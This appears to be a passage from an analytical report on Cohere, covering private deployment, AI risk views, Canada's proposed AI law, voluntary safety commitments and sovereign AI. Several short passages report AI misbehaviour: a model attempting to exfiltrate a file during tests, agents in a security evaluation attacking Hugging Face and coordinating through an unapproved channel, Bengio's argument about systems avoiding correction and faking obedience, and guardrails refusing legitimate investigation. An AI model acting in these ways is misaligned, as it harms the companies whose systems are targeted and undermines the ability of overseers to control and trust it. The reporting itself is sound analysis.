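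With private deployment, the software finds the same passages but sends them to a copy of the model on the bank's own servers, so neither the question nor the accounts leave the bank.

| | Vendor-hosted service | The bank's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the bakery's accounts? | People with access at the bank or the vendor, including anyone who breaks into either | People with access at the bank, including anyone who breaks in |
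| Can the vendor train on them? | It has the data, so the bank relies on the contract | No, because it never receives them |
| Who can cut off access? | The vendor, or a government with power over it | Mainly the bank, though the vendor can withhold updates or end the licence |
| Who can spot misuse? | The bank and the vendor | The bank alone |

Cohere (2025) also counts a customer's virtual private cloud, a walled-off part of a cloud company's data centre, as private deployment. Cohere has no access to the data there either, but the cloud company still owns the machines and could shut them off. This matters to governments that worry about foreign control of their technology.

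A vendor can also refuse individual requests. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating a cyberattack on itself. It switched to a Chinese model after the guardrails on leading American models interfered with the work, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison quoted Hugging Face's explanation that the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and that it ran the replacement model on its own systems. Investigators needed to submit real attack commands, which they could do with a model they controlled.

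### What stays the same on the bank's own servers

The model makes the same mistakes wherever it runs. If the bank's search finds last year's contract, the loan officer gets an outdated answer. Bias does not depend on the server's location either. For a model that summarises résumés for hiring managers inside a company's virtual private cloud, Cohere's own safety framework rates both the likelihood and the severity of discriminatory outcomes as high. That assessment is more cautious about bias than Kon's remarks about lending.

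AI search may make misuse by insiders easier. Kon promoted it as a way to reach sensitive data scattered across silos, but silos also stop employees from reading files they have no reason to see. If a bank's search tool ignores the permissions on the original files, a teller can find a neighbour's mortgage by asking for it. The bank has to copy all the permissions to the new system and keep them up to date.

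An agent can also go beyond its instructions, a risk that Cohere's framework lists as "excessive agency". According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), Cohere said in October 2026 that a model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba had, on rare occasions in tests, tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere could not tell whether this was deliberate or left over from training. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* calls it a "comforting idea" that data cannot leave when customers run a model on their own servers. Cohere has a commercial interest in the story, but its general point is sound. In the test, the lack of an internet connection blocked the attempt. A bank whose agents need to send email or look things up online can't cut them off from the internet completely.

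Private deployment also puts other people at risk, because the developer can't see misuse. Where Cohere can see how customers use its models, it watches for attempts to produce harmful material and revokes abusers' accounts. Its framework leaves customers to monitor their own private deployments. A large bank may do this well, but a fraudster with a private copy of a model has no reason to do it.

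### The extinction debate

It is unknown whether Kon thinks advanced AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, which is the most disputed question about AI risk. Jacobs raised it with the whole panel, but when Kon's turn came, Jacobs asked him about overregulation instead.

His colleagues have been much less reserved. Mollman reported that Gomez in 2023 called debating extinction by a superintelligent AI "an absurd use of our time" and thought such a takeover exceptionally improbable. He wanted attention on problems like bot farms and chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's oversight. Pineau told AFP in May 2026 that some people had made the public afraid of AI instead of helping it understand the real risks, which she listed as job disruption, data privacy and infrastructure security. Frosst spoke to AI safety trainees in Toronto in June 2026. *Cohere co-founder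 Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026) reports that he considers much of the talk about existential risk unrealistic, including scenarios in which machines escape their servers.

Gomez's emphasis has changed since 2023. Kervin (2026) reports in *AI companies need to show their work* that he was still challenging doomsday predictions at a conference in September 2026. But in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a Cohere essay from that month, he wrote "I do not downplay the risks" and warned that cyberattacks were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving.

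Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes the opposing case. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger comes from building capable systems that pursue goals. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction. Training rewards behaviour that evaluators approve of, so a capable system could learn to appear obedient without being obedient. The argument doesn't assume that the system is conscious or malicious. Bengio now leads LawZero, a non-profit whose planned "Scientist AI" would evaluate and oversee other systems without pursuing goals of its own, according to RBC.

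This is also why waiting for evidence may be a mistake. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that older high-risk industries became safer by learning from accidents. That method fails if the first serious accident is irreversible, or if capabilities improve faster than safeguards. Gomez may be right that a takeover is very unlikely, but even a small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify considerable preparation.

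Frosst and Bengio disagree less than they seem to. Frosst thinks safety means that a model follows its deployer's written instructions. Bengio fears that developers don't know how to guarantee this for a very capable agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that hundreds of agents had joined in, coordinating through a channel nobody had approved. The incident makes it hard to dismiss machines breaking out of their test environments as unrealistic, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, sees it as a small example of what Bengio describes, a system that persistently pursues a task in ways its makers did not want.

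### Which risks Cohere's framework covers

Cohere published its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework in February 2025, while Kon was president. It covers malicious uses, such as malware and child sexual abuse material, and harm from ordinary use, such as discrimination and insecure code. It also covers attacks on the models, including theft and tampering with training data. In announcing the framework, Cohere (2025) said it was "not focused on speculative risks". The framework concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It sets no danger thresholds for nuclear weapons, autonomy or self-replication because, Cohere says, research on such risks is immature. For example, Cohere says studies of biological risk do not systematically compare language models with tools like the internet.

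That was a reasonable complaint about the research, but the framework has its own weakness. Cohere considers a model safe to launch if tests show no significant decline from earlier versions. A new model could pass all of those tests and still have a dangerous new ability that nobody had thought to test for.

The framework also rates malware as unlikely because companies usually control how their staff use internal tools. That reasoning doesn't apply to Command A+, which anyone can download.

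Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management group, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and the leader, Anthropic, scored only 34%. These scores measure written commitments, so they don't show that Cohere's models are the most dangerous, and Cohere lost some points because it deliberately left out catastrophic risks. That choice is harder to defend after July 2026, because agents that break into another company's systems now meet Cohere's own standard of an observable risk.

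## What rules did Kon and Cohere want, in Canada and internationally?

For most of Kon's time as president, Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have put binding duties on Cohere. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, tabled it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27. AIDA would have set requirements for "high-impact" AI systems and banned uses that could cause serious harm. The first version left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

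Gomez said he had "no idea" whether AIDA would apply to Cohere's technology, as Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Businesses warn Ottawa’s proposal for AI rules are too vague*. He also thought fines of up to $25 million, or 5% of revenue, could scare off investors. That was a reasonable worry for a company of Cohere's size, since a fine of C$25 million (about US$18 million) would have taken most of its annualised revenue, which was still only US$22 million in March 2024.

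Champagne sent the House industry committee a long set of amendments on 28 November 2023, according to *Bill C-27* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken. His department's guide to the amendments (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023) lists seven classes of high-impact use: employment, access to services, biometrics, content moderation, health care, courts and policing. The amendments added duties for general-purpose systems, which people can adapt to many tasks. They also gave a proposed AI and Data Commissioner within the department the power to audit companies and test their systems.

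MPs were still reviewing the bill clause by clause in committee, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025 at Justin Trudeau's request. Pending bills die when a session ends this way, and a government that wants to revive one has to start again from first reading, according to Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025).

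### Kon's warning about leaving Canada

When Maclean's raised AIDA with Kon in early 2023, he said that AI needed "reasonable guardrails" but that lawmakers should think about its economic and social value. He added that he had become an American. Companies could also become American, he said, by making a subsidiary the parent, and that "would be a real shame".

Kon was blunter a year later at the Empire Club of Canada. When Jacobs asked whether overregulation could push companies like Cohere away, he answered "a hundred percent". He said that if Canada had onerous rules on copyright, deployment or risk, "we just move to the US, unfortunately". He didn't expect this to happen. He called the Canadian government open-minded and liked that Champagne was working with his American and British counterparts. Kon wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, as the Food and Drug Administration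 could for medicine in the United States, without a "Czar on top".

Changing the parent company on paper would probably have achieved little. The amended AIDA covered systems sold in international or interprovincial trade, so an American Cohere would have owed the same duties when it sold to a Canadian bank. Moving the business itself was a more serious threat. Kon told the panel that 99.9% of Cohere's revenue came from outside Canada, so a Cohere that really operated from San Francisco could have escaped AIDA on nearly everything it sold. AIDA never became law, so nobody tested the threat. Cohere has since promised to keep its headquarters in Canada as part of its federal funding deal.

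Copyright was the first item on Kon's list. Companies copy huge amounts of text to train language models, and Canada has no copyright exemption for text and data mining. The EU has one, although rights holders can opt out. Some groups wanted AIDA to cover copyright, but Cohere asked MPs to leave it to a separate federal consultation. A company training models in Canada therefore faced some legal risk whatever happened to AIDA. Moving to the United States wouldn't necessarily have removed that risk, because developers there rely on fair use, a flexible defence that courts apply case by case. In February 2025, a group of publishers that included the Toronto Star sued Cohere in New York over its use of their articles.

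### What Cohere asked Parliament for

On 1 March 2024, two weeks after the panel, Cohere sent the committee its proposals in *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024). Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of government affairs, signed it, and Kon's name does not appear on it. In the brief, Cohere supported a general law on AI, which is not what Kon had said he wanted. Cohere also didn't ask MPs to remove the office of commissioner, even though a commissioner with the power to audit companies in many industries is close to Kon's "Czar".

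The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Kon was answering in a lightning round, while Carroll was commenting on a pending government bill. A company can prefer to have no general AI law and still try to improve a proposed one. AIDA also left some room for sector regulators. For example, the amended bill excluded medical devices from the high-impact health class because Health Canada already regulates them.

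But Kon's approach leaves a gap around Cohere's own product. A health regulator can test a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator can examine a bank's lending, but neither is clearly responsible for the language model that the tool and the bank both use. Hiring also has no obvious regulator under this approach, because it happens in every sector.

Most of Cohere's requests would have narrowed the law. It wanted "high-impact" to cover only systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It complained that the draft would cover any AI used at any stage of employment, even if a human made the final decision. It wanted the same risk threshold for most duties on general-purpose systems and for outside assessments, since these assessments can be expensive and few experts can do them. Systems already on the market would be exempt unless someone significantly modified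 them after the law took effect, whereas the government's version gave them a deadline to comply. Cohere also asked for a general clause requiring proportionality.

The government had partly addressed this. The guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said that a low-risk use within a high-impact class would need only minimal safeguards, and that companies could fit their internal accountability rules to their size. But regulations would set much of the detail later, so Cohere had reason to want the limits in the law itself.

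Much larger companies wanted changes similar to those sought by Cohere, a Canadian start-up that described itself as a distinct voice because it sells only to organisations. Openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #109 for Industry, Science and Technology* records Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all asking the same committee to tie the rules more closely to risk and to other countries' laws. Amazon's representative asked whether autocorrect would count as high-impact if a police officer used it to fill out a traffic ticket. Microsoft's representative cited a law firm's comparison with 11 examples of AIDA going further than the EU's AI Act. The fixed costs of compliance do, however, fall harder on small companies.

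Civil society groups thought business already had too much influence. In a December 2023 letter to the committee, published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA 2023), they complained that the government's list of consultations showed "a profound bias towards businesses".

### Who is responsible for a hiring tool?

Suppose a software company uses Cohere's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retailer runs the tool to decide whom to interview. Employment is the first class on the government's list, so the tool would be high-impact. Cohere's model would probably count as a general-purpose system. The table compares Cohere's proposals with the main duties in the amended bill, as set out in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023).

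| Duty | Amended AIDA | With Cohere's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the training data and reduce bias in the model | Cohere | Cohere, but only if the model poses a significant or systemic risk |
| Assess foreseeable harms and test safeguards before release | Cohere for the model, the software company for the tool | The software company or the retailer, with "appropriate support" from Cohere |
| Get an outside assessment of the general-purpose system | Cohere | Cohere, but only if the system poses a significant risk |
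| Help the public identify AI-generated output | Cohere | The software company or the retailer |
| Provide human oversight of the tool | The software company builds in the features and the retailer supplies the people | The same, if the tool still counts as high-impact |
| Stop the tool and report serious harm | The retailer | The same, if the tool still counts as high-impact |

The tool would probably still count, because a biased ranking can deny people jobs on grounds such as race or age, but a program that only schedules interviews probably would not. That part of Cohere's proposal seems sensible.

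The change to the model maker's duties is harder to defend. Under the amended bill, the software company had to ensure that someone had dealt with data quality and bias in the underlying model and written a model card, which describes the model. Cohere wanted to free most model makers from those duties but proposed no matching change for the software company. The software company could then have been legally responsible for work that Cohere had no legal duty to do.

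Cohere's main argument was that the deployer, the organisation that uses a model for a particular purpose, is usually best placed to foresee harm. The deployer decides what the model is for and who sees the results. It may also train the model further on its own data (fine-tuning), which can change the risks. Private deployment strengthens the argument, because Cohere can't see how the model is being used. If a retailer runs a hiring tool built on Cohere's model on its own servers, Cohere can't see whether the tool keeps rejecting older applicants.

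The brief also cites three academic studies, by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), Cao and colleagues (2022) and Steed and colleagues (2022). Cohere takes them to show that measuring or reducing bias in a base model doesn't reliably predict or reduce bias in products built on it. All three predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about current models. Even if the finding still holds, it is mainly a reason to test the finished tool and doesn't imply that the developer should do less.

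The retailer can find out that the tool ranks women lower, but it may not be able to tell why. Even with a private copy of the model, it doesn't have Cohere's training data. It can try changing the instructions, which closed the racial gap in approvals in the mortgage experiment described earlier. If that fails, it may have to pay for retraining or switch models. A flaw in the base model could also affect many of Cohere's customers, and it would be wasteful for each to discover it separately.

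AIDA would have required Cohere to assess only "reasonably foreseeable" uses. Hiring is clearly one of them, since Cohere's own safety framework treats discrimination by a résumé summariser as a high risk. Cohere was right that deployers should monitor how they use a model, but the amended bill already required that. The developer should test the model before release and tell customers about its weaknesses.

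### The voluntary commitments

Cohere was much more willing to make voluntary promises. Kon told Maclean's about an early one, a set of best practices that Cohere's co-founders had helped write with OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The three companies published it in 2022, calling on developers to reduce sources of bias in their training data and document their models' known weaknesses, both of which involve work on the base model.

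Canada's voluntary code followed in September 2023, as Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Cohere, Coveo, Ada sign on to Ottawa’s voluntary code for generative AI*. Developers that signed, including Cohere, promised to assess potential harms, look for weaknesses by trying to make their systems misbehave, and guide companies building on them. Developers of publicly available tools also promised to get outside audits before release, disclose the kinds of training data they had used, and provide a free way to detect AI-generated content, starting with audio and video.

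Five months later, Cohere told MPs that it would be "commercially unreasonable" to make developers of base models provide free detection software. This doesn't quite contradict the code, since the promise covered public tools and Cohere mostly sells text models to businesses. But Cohere clearly preferred making a promise to having a legal duty.

In an open letter, 45 organisations and academics compared the code to "a statement of principles" and objected that its fairness provisions didn't mention privacy or questionable data practices. Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, refused to support the code for the opposite reason, dismissing it as a product of exaggerated fears about AI. The larger weakness is that the commitments are not binding. The government meant the code as an interim step until AIDA passed, but AIDA never passed.

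Cohere does not appear to have publicly campaigned for AIDA. In April 2023, researchers and technology executives, including Bengio, signed a letter urging MPs to pass it. Hemmadi (2023), in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law*, names only some of the 78 signatories, none of them from Cohere. Gomez had criticised the bill in the same publication six days earlier.

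Cohere also signed the White House's voluntary commitments in September 2023 and endorsed the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In its brief, Cohere said it was the only generative AI developer to have joined both, as well as the Canadian code.

Cohere went further in May 2024, when it joined 15 other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and say which risks they would consider intolerable, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But Cohere's framework sets no threshold for several of the gravest risks, so the promise means little for them.

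*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) also lists Cohere as a signatory. This code is voluntary too, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding rules on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety. In 2026 Cohere signed the provider section of a second EU code, on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission (2026). In Canada it had argued that deployers should be mainly responsible for marking such content.

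Cohere has accepted duties in Europe that it resisted in Canada, and it is planning a merger with a German company. That counts against the idea that such rules drive AI companies away. But it doesn't fully refute Kon, because Europe is a much bigger market than Canada and companies will accept stricter rules to stay in it.

### Which countries' rules should Canada match?

Cohere's broadest request was for interoperability, meaning that a company meeting one country's AI rules should largely meet other countries' rules too. This would spare companies from repeating similar tests and paperwork in every country, and small companies would probably benefit most.

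Cohere wanted AIDA to align with the rules in the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia and the EU, but no single Canadian law could have matched them all. Cohere's own brief describes how much these governments differed. The EU was finishing a detailed law, Britain was relying on voluntary measures, and President Biden's executive order concentrated on the most powerful models. Cohere cited the EU where European rules were narrower than AIDA and Britain where it had not legislated, so in practice "alignment" always meant a lighter law.

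The gap has widened since then. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply that August, and its marking rules followed in August 2026. If Canada adopted the US approach, its exporters would still have to meet EU rules to sell in Europe, while adopting the EU's approach would give Canada stricter rules than its largest trading partner. A more modest option is to accept the documents companies already prepare for the EU. Cohere would have little extra to do, and most of the extra work would fall on Canadian companies that don't sell in Europe.

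In late 2026 Canada still appears to have no general AI statute to align with rules elsewhere. openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) lists Bill C-27 as never having become law. Canada relies instead on older laws on, for example, privacy, human rights and medical devices, along with a directive on automated decisions in the federal government. This is closer to what Kon wanted than to what Cohere's brief supported, but it came about because a bill failed, not because anyone designed a system of sector rules.

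The retailer in the hiring example still can't legally discriminate, but AIDA would also have required it to test the tool's safeguards and publish a description of how it uses the tool. A rejected applicant can file a human rights complaint, but first has to suspect that the ranking was biased.

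## What did Kon want Canada to do to build its own AI industry?

Kon wanted Canadian governments and companies to buy Canadian AI. Almost everything he said on the subject comes from the Empire Club panel of February 2024, where he said 99.9% of Cohere's revenue came from abroad because "Canadian companies don't even call us." On annualised revenue of US$22 million, the Canadian share would have been about US$22,000.

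His main example was telecoms, Hemmadi (2024) reported that day in *Cohere’s Martin Kon wants corporate Canada to pick up the phone*. Deutsche Telekom, SK Telecom, Verizon and Vodafone had all shown interest in Cohere, but no Canadian carrier had called. Kon said that he and his colleagues knew the carriers' chief executives personally, so it is unclear why Cohere didn't call them.

He also said that Cohere's press releases named San Francisco beside Toronto as a headquarters because Canadian companies then took it more seriously, while Americans did not care. He called this "so sad". By contrast, he said, major German companies all used the local developer Aleph Alpha, and major French companies used Mistral. He said the German and French governments supported their companies "very deeply", but Canada's so far had not.

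### Why were Canadian companies slow to buy?

Kon said Canadian companies adopt technology late and look to the United States first when they do. He blamed both problems largely on a national inferiority complex.

Good data presented at the same event supported the first claim. Angus Lockheart of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, said that 3.7% of Canadian businesses used AI, up from 2.4% in 2019. Canada ranked 20th of 38 countries, and Danish businesses were nearly five times as likely to use it. Lockheart explained that more than 70% of businesses were still trying to work out what AI could do for them, and that small ones struggled to pay for the data systems and skills they would need. These reasons had little to do with confidence. Nearly 20% of businesses with more than 100 employees had adopted AI, compared with less than 3% of small ones.

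Mara Lederman, the health-AI executive on the panel, offered weak competition as a different explanation. A company that can pass higher costs on to its customers has little reason to risk money on new technology. When she told Canadian hospital executives that her software could free up beds sooner, some asked why they would want that, since nobody paid them for treating more patients. She also said the American market for health technology was about a hundred times larger than Canada's.

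Lederman's account explains late adoption better than Kon's does, because a hospital with no reason to free up beds won't buy the software from anyone, Canadian or American. Kon partly agreed, complaining that regulation shielded some Canadian industries from competition. Kon's account is more useful for the narrower question of why a Canadian company that had decided to buy AI would overlook a local supplier.

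### "Be a customer"

Kon advised government to "be a customer". Canada would hold the presidency of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, in 2025. He said Cohere had been in Ottawa the week before the panel, urging officials to build something in the 11 months that remained. Canada could then show the other members working services instead of issuing another statement about AI.

Kon suggested easy projects, such as helping people find information on immigration and taxes. He had waited five hours to renew his Ontario health card and thought AI could spare others that wait. He believed citizens would come to trust AI if such services worked. But Ontario issues health cards, so the federal government couldn't have fixed that queue by itself. Provinces also run most of the health system, where he saw some of the largest savings.

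This was obviously in Cohere's interest, but it was still sensible. A government that buys a service, unlike one that gives a company a grant, finds out whether the service works and can stop paying if it doesn't.

Tony Gaffney, who ran the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, argued for public spending on computing power (compute), which Kon did not ask for. Gaffney called the shortage of compute a national supply chain risk and said that students and researchers considering Canada now asked about compute first. He wanted Ottawa to secure supplies directly, as Britain and other countries were doing. Chris Walker, chief executive of the Toronto chip designer Untether AI, wanted hardware and software companies to develop their products together. He also wanted public bodies to favour products designed in Canada, which is closer to Kon's position.

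### What Ottawa did

The federal government acted on compute first. Its 2024 budget, two months after the panel, included a C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. According to Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure*, C$700 million of that was for building data centres and C$300 million was for a fund that helps companies pay for compute. Most of the rest was for public supercomputers.

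Cohere was the first company to receive money under the strategy. Ottawa announced up to C$240 million in December 2024 and finalised the agreement on 20 March 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025). The money covers up to a third of a C$725 million project. According to The Logic's *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan*, the project consisted of buying processing power from a new Canadian data centre that CoreWeave, an American company, would open that year.

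The government's agreement with Cohere came later and was much vaguer than the purchase Kon had asked for. They signed a memorandum on using AI in the public service in August 2025, two months after the G7 summit in Alberta and the same month Kon gave up the presidency. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere and Mistral see the upside*, describes the memorandum as a non-binding agreement to test Cohere's tools inside departments and for delivering public services. Ottawa does not appear to have published results from any federal service that runs on Cohere's models, so the public can't yet judge whether the government has become the lead user Kon wanted.

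Canadian companies did start buying from Cohere. By October 2025 its customers included RBC and Bell, and Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, had helped arrange the Bell deal. Solomon said he was following the example of President Macron, who had phoned the heads of leading French companies and urged them to buy from Mistral. Mistral's customers include the French defence ministry, the telecoms company Orange and the insurer Axa.

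The change probably had more to do with the US government than with anything Kon said about Canadian confidence. Hemmadi reports that governments and companies were looking for alternatives to American AI because they feared the United States could switch it off. Frosst said in 2025 that "being Canadian is an asset", a year and a half after the company had been putting San Francisco in its press releases to impress Canadians.

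In October 2026, the federal government committed to buying up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. The purchase was part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion, according to Potter (2026) in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*. The Prime Minister of Canada announced that the government will invest in stages and check Cohere's progress on its commitments, which include at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030. At a valuation of C$35.7 billion, the full investment would buy roughly 4.5% of the company. A stake that small usually gives an owner little power over decisions, so Ottawa's influence depends mostly on the conditions it attached.

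Together, the two investments total up to C$1.84 billion. Kon had asked the federal government to be a customer, but it mainly became a funder and shareholder.

### What makes AI sovereign?

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can use and control without depending on a foreign government or company. People disagree about how much of the system has to be domestic. BetaKit's *What Canada’s AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* criticizes Ottawa for applying the word to data-centre funding, cloud partnerships and promises about where data would stay, without a single standard for all of them.

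On 26 November 2026, Ottawa announced an expansion of its compute fund from C$300 million to C$1 billion and defined which providers count as sovereign under the fund. A sovereign provider must be incorporated in Canada, have "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", and run its machines and keep and process data in the country. The fund will pay up to 80% of a company's eligible costs with such a provider, and up to 50% with the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign one. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, notes that both kinds of provider had previously qualified for 67%.

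That is a large preference. If a start-up can rent the machines it needs from a foreign subsidiary for C$1 million, it pays C$500,000 after the subsidy. A Canadian provider could charge C$2.5 million for the same machines and the start-up would still pay C$500,000, while the public's share would rise from C$500,000 to C$2 million. Actual prices may be much closer, and the preference may help Canadian providers grow until they can compete, but the start-up has little reason to object if they never become competitive.

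The definition applies only to this fund and covers companies that supply computing power. A language model depends on more than computing power, and a country can control some parts of the system without controlling others. RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides the system into seven layers and rates each for five kinds of risk. The simpler version below is enough to show where Cohere fits.

| Layer | What full Canadian control would require | Where Cohere stands |
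|---|---|---|
| Data location | Data stays on computers in Canada | Possible for any customer that runs the model on its own computers in Canada |
| Legal jurisdiction | No foreign court can order anyone to hand the data over | A US court could probably reach data that Cohere itself holds, because the company operates in the United States |
| Ownership | Canadians own the company and make its decisions | Canadian incorporation and headquarters, but major investors include Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group |
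| Model | A Canadian organisation trains the model and holds its weights | Cohere does both |
| Data centre | A Canadian company runs the machines | Cohere's subsidised computing power comes from CoreWeave |
| Chips | Canada can design and make them | Cohere relies on foreign chips |

Legal jurisdiction is the layer people most easily misunderstand. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data stored in other countries. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, explains in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that a court considers whether a company has enough links to the United States and has possession, custody or control of the records, not who owns the company. A Canadian company with American operations can therefore receive an order just as Microsoft can.

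Cohere has operations in the United States. In 2024 Kon said that 40% of its staff were there, and it still had a sizeable share of its workforce and business there in late 2025. Private deployment mostly solves this problem for Cohere's customers, because Cohere can't hand over data it never receives, but it doesn't help a customer with American operations of its own, such as a bank with branches in New York.

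Ottawa's guidance is stricter than the rules of its compute fund. According to Geist, the Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, says the government has full legal control only if it runs the service itself or the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. Cohere's hosted service would probably fail this test, but its model could pass if a department ran it on government computers. So how a department installs the model may matter more than the company being Canadian.

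### An American data centre in a sovereign strategy

A Canadian taxpayer could fairly ask why Canada paid for time on machines from CoreWeave, an American company, as part of a sovereign compute strategy. CoreWeave would presumably get only the lower rate under the new fund's rules, because it fails the ownership test. A taxpayer could ask similar questions about Cohere's investors and chips.

Cohere holds that sovereignty means controlling the parts of AI that matter and doesn't require a country to make everything itself. Michael Pelosi of Cohere argued in September 2026 that Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control (Potter, 2026, *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question*). Deloitte likewise says that a system can meet sovereign requirements without using only Canadian suppliers. *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* (Lowey, 2026) reports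 that experts at an August 2026 webinar also thought Canada could protect itself without owning all the technology. They noted that France and Germany use American cloud services under local rules.

Cohere is right that self-sufficiency is unrealistic, since even Nvidia depends on a factory in Taiwan. The Logic reported that Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan, who helped design the federal compute strategy, concluded in a later report that Canada couldn't be self-sufficient, partly because it doesn't make its own AI chips. They wanted Ottawa either to support Cohere or to pool compute with other middle powers and develop open-source models.

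But if a country only needs to control the parts that matter, someone has to decide which those are, and companies tend to choose the ones they sell. Cohere sells models that customers can run themselves. John Weigelt, who agreed with Pelosi on stage, works for Microsoft, which sells cloud services. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has said that sovereignty means letting countries control their citizens' data and adapt AI to their own languages and cultures, which they can do while renting ChatGPT.

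A more neutral way to choose is to ask what would happen if a foreign supplier cut off access. Some layers would fail at once and others only after years, and some are much easier to replace than others.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to AI models because of a US "national security" order, the Canadian news site Digital Journal reported. At about the same time, the site published Sandle's *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever* (2026), an article on the federal compute strategy. Frosst had warned eight months earlier that the United States was willing to turn off access to technology for political reasons. The cut-off showed that the risk was real, but how much one order should worry Canada depends on whom such orders cover and how long they last.

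If a Canadian federal department rents an American company's AI model to answer questions about taxes, and the U.S. government orders that company to stop providing it, the service stops the same day, even if the data is stored in Canada. This is a serious weakness in Lehane's definition.

If the department instead runs Cohere's model on its own computers, the service continues. An American order could stop Cohere from buying new chips, but it wouldn't disable chips the department already has.

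The CoreWeave arrangement falls between these cases. If the department used a service that Cohere hosted in CoreWeave's data centre, the US government could try to order CoreWeave to shut it off, even though the building is in Canada. Cohere would still have its model and could move it to another data centre if it found one with enough free machines. That might take days or months, depending on how much spare capacity Canada had. This is a good argument for the subsidies to Canadian-owned data centres, even if controlling Cohere's model matters more.

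Losing access to new American chips would affect a country more slowly. It could keep running today's models for years, but Cohere would struggle to train competitive new ones. The department's tax service would still work, but its model would fall further behind every year.

The cut-off therefore supports Cohere's claim that a country can be much safer without being self-sufficient. It doesn't show that Canada needs Cohere, because a department could also protect itself by downloading and running an open model from Mistral or another developer. Buying from Cohere adds a supplier under Canadian law that can update and repair the model, which is valuable, but less so than having a working copy of some model at all.

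### Buying the German local hero

In 2024 Kon told the Empire Club that Aleph Alpha didn't have "anywhere near the same quality technology" as Cohere, but that German companies used it anyway because it was a "local hero".

In April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced that they planned to merge, and they signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to Soltys (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. Cohere says the combined company will have more than 1,000 employees and that Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will become a research centre. Neither company appears to have announced that the deal has closed.

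The $20 billion figure in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) is probably the value of the combined company, not the price of Aleph Alpha, because investors valued Cohere at US$20.5 billion the following month.

The merger doesn't prove Kon wrong about the technology. Aleph Alpha may have improved since 2024. dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported that it was still developing its own models in October 2026, when it released Kolibri, a model for public administration and industry. But Cohere also had a reason to want the company even if its models were worse. Cohere's announcement mentions long-standing public sector partnerships in Canada and Europe, and a German ministry that wants a local supplier may prefer a company with a headquarters in Berlin. Cohere is now acquiring some of the "local hero" status that Kon had recognized as valuable.

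The deal also suggests a risk in backing national champions. By Kon's account, Aleph Alpha had the loyal domestic customers and government support that he wanted for Cohere, yet it is joining a larger foreign company and giving up its name. Buyers who choose a supplier out of loyalty put less pressure on it to improve, and may leave it less able to compete abroad. One case can't prove that such support does harm, since Aleph Alpha might have struggled sooner without it.

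The merger complicates ownership and control for Canada. The October agreement requires Cohere to keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, which it can do while also having a second headquarters. But Cohere will also have a major German investor, many employees under German law and commitments to Germany. If the two governments ever wanted the same scarce engineers or computing power, Canada's stake of about 4.5% might not be enough to give it priority. However, spreading the company across two allied countries gives each government less to fear from a change of policy in Washington.

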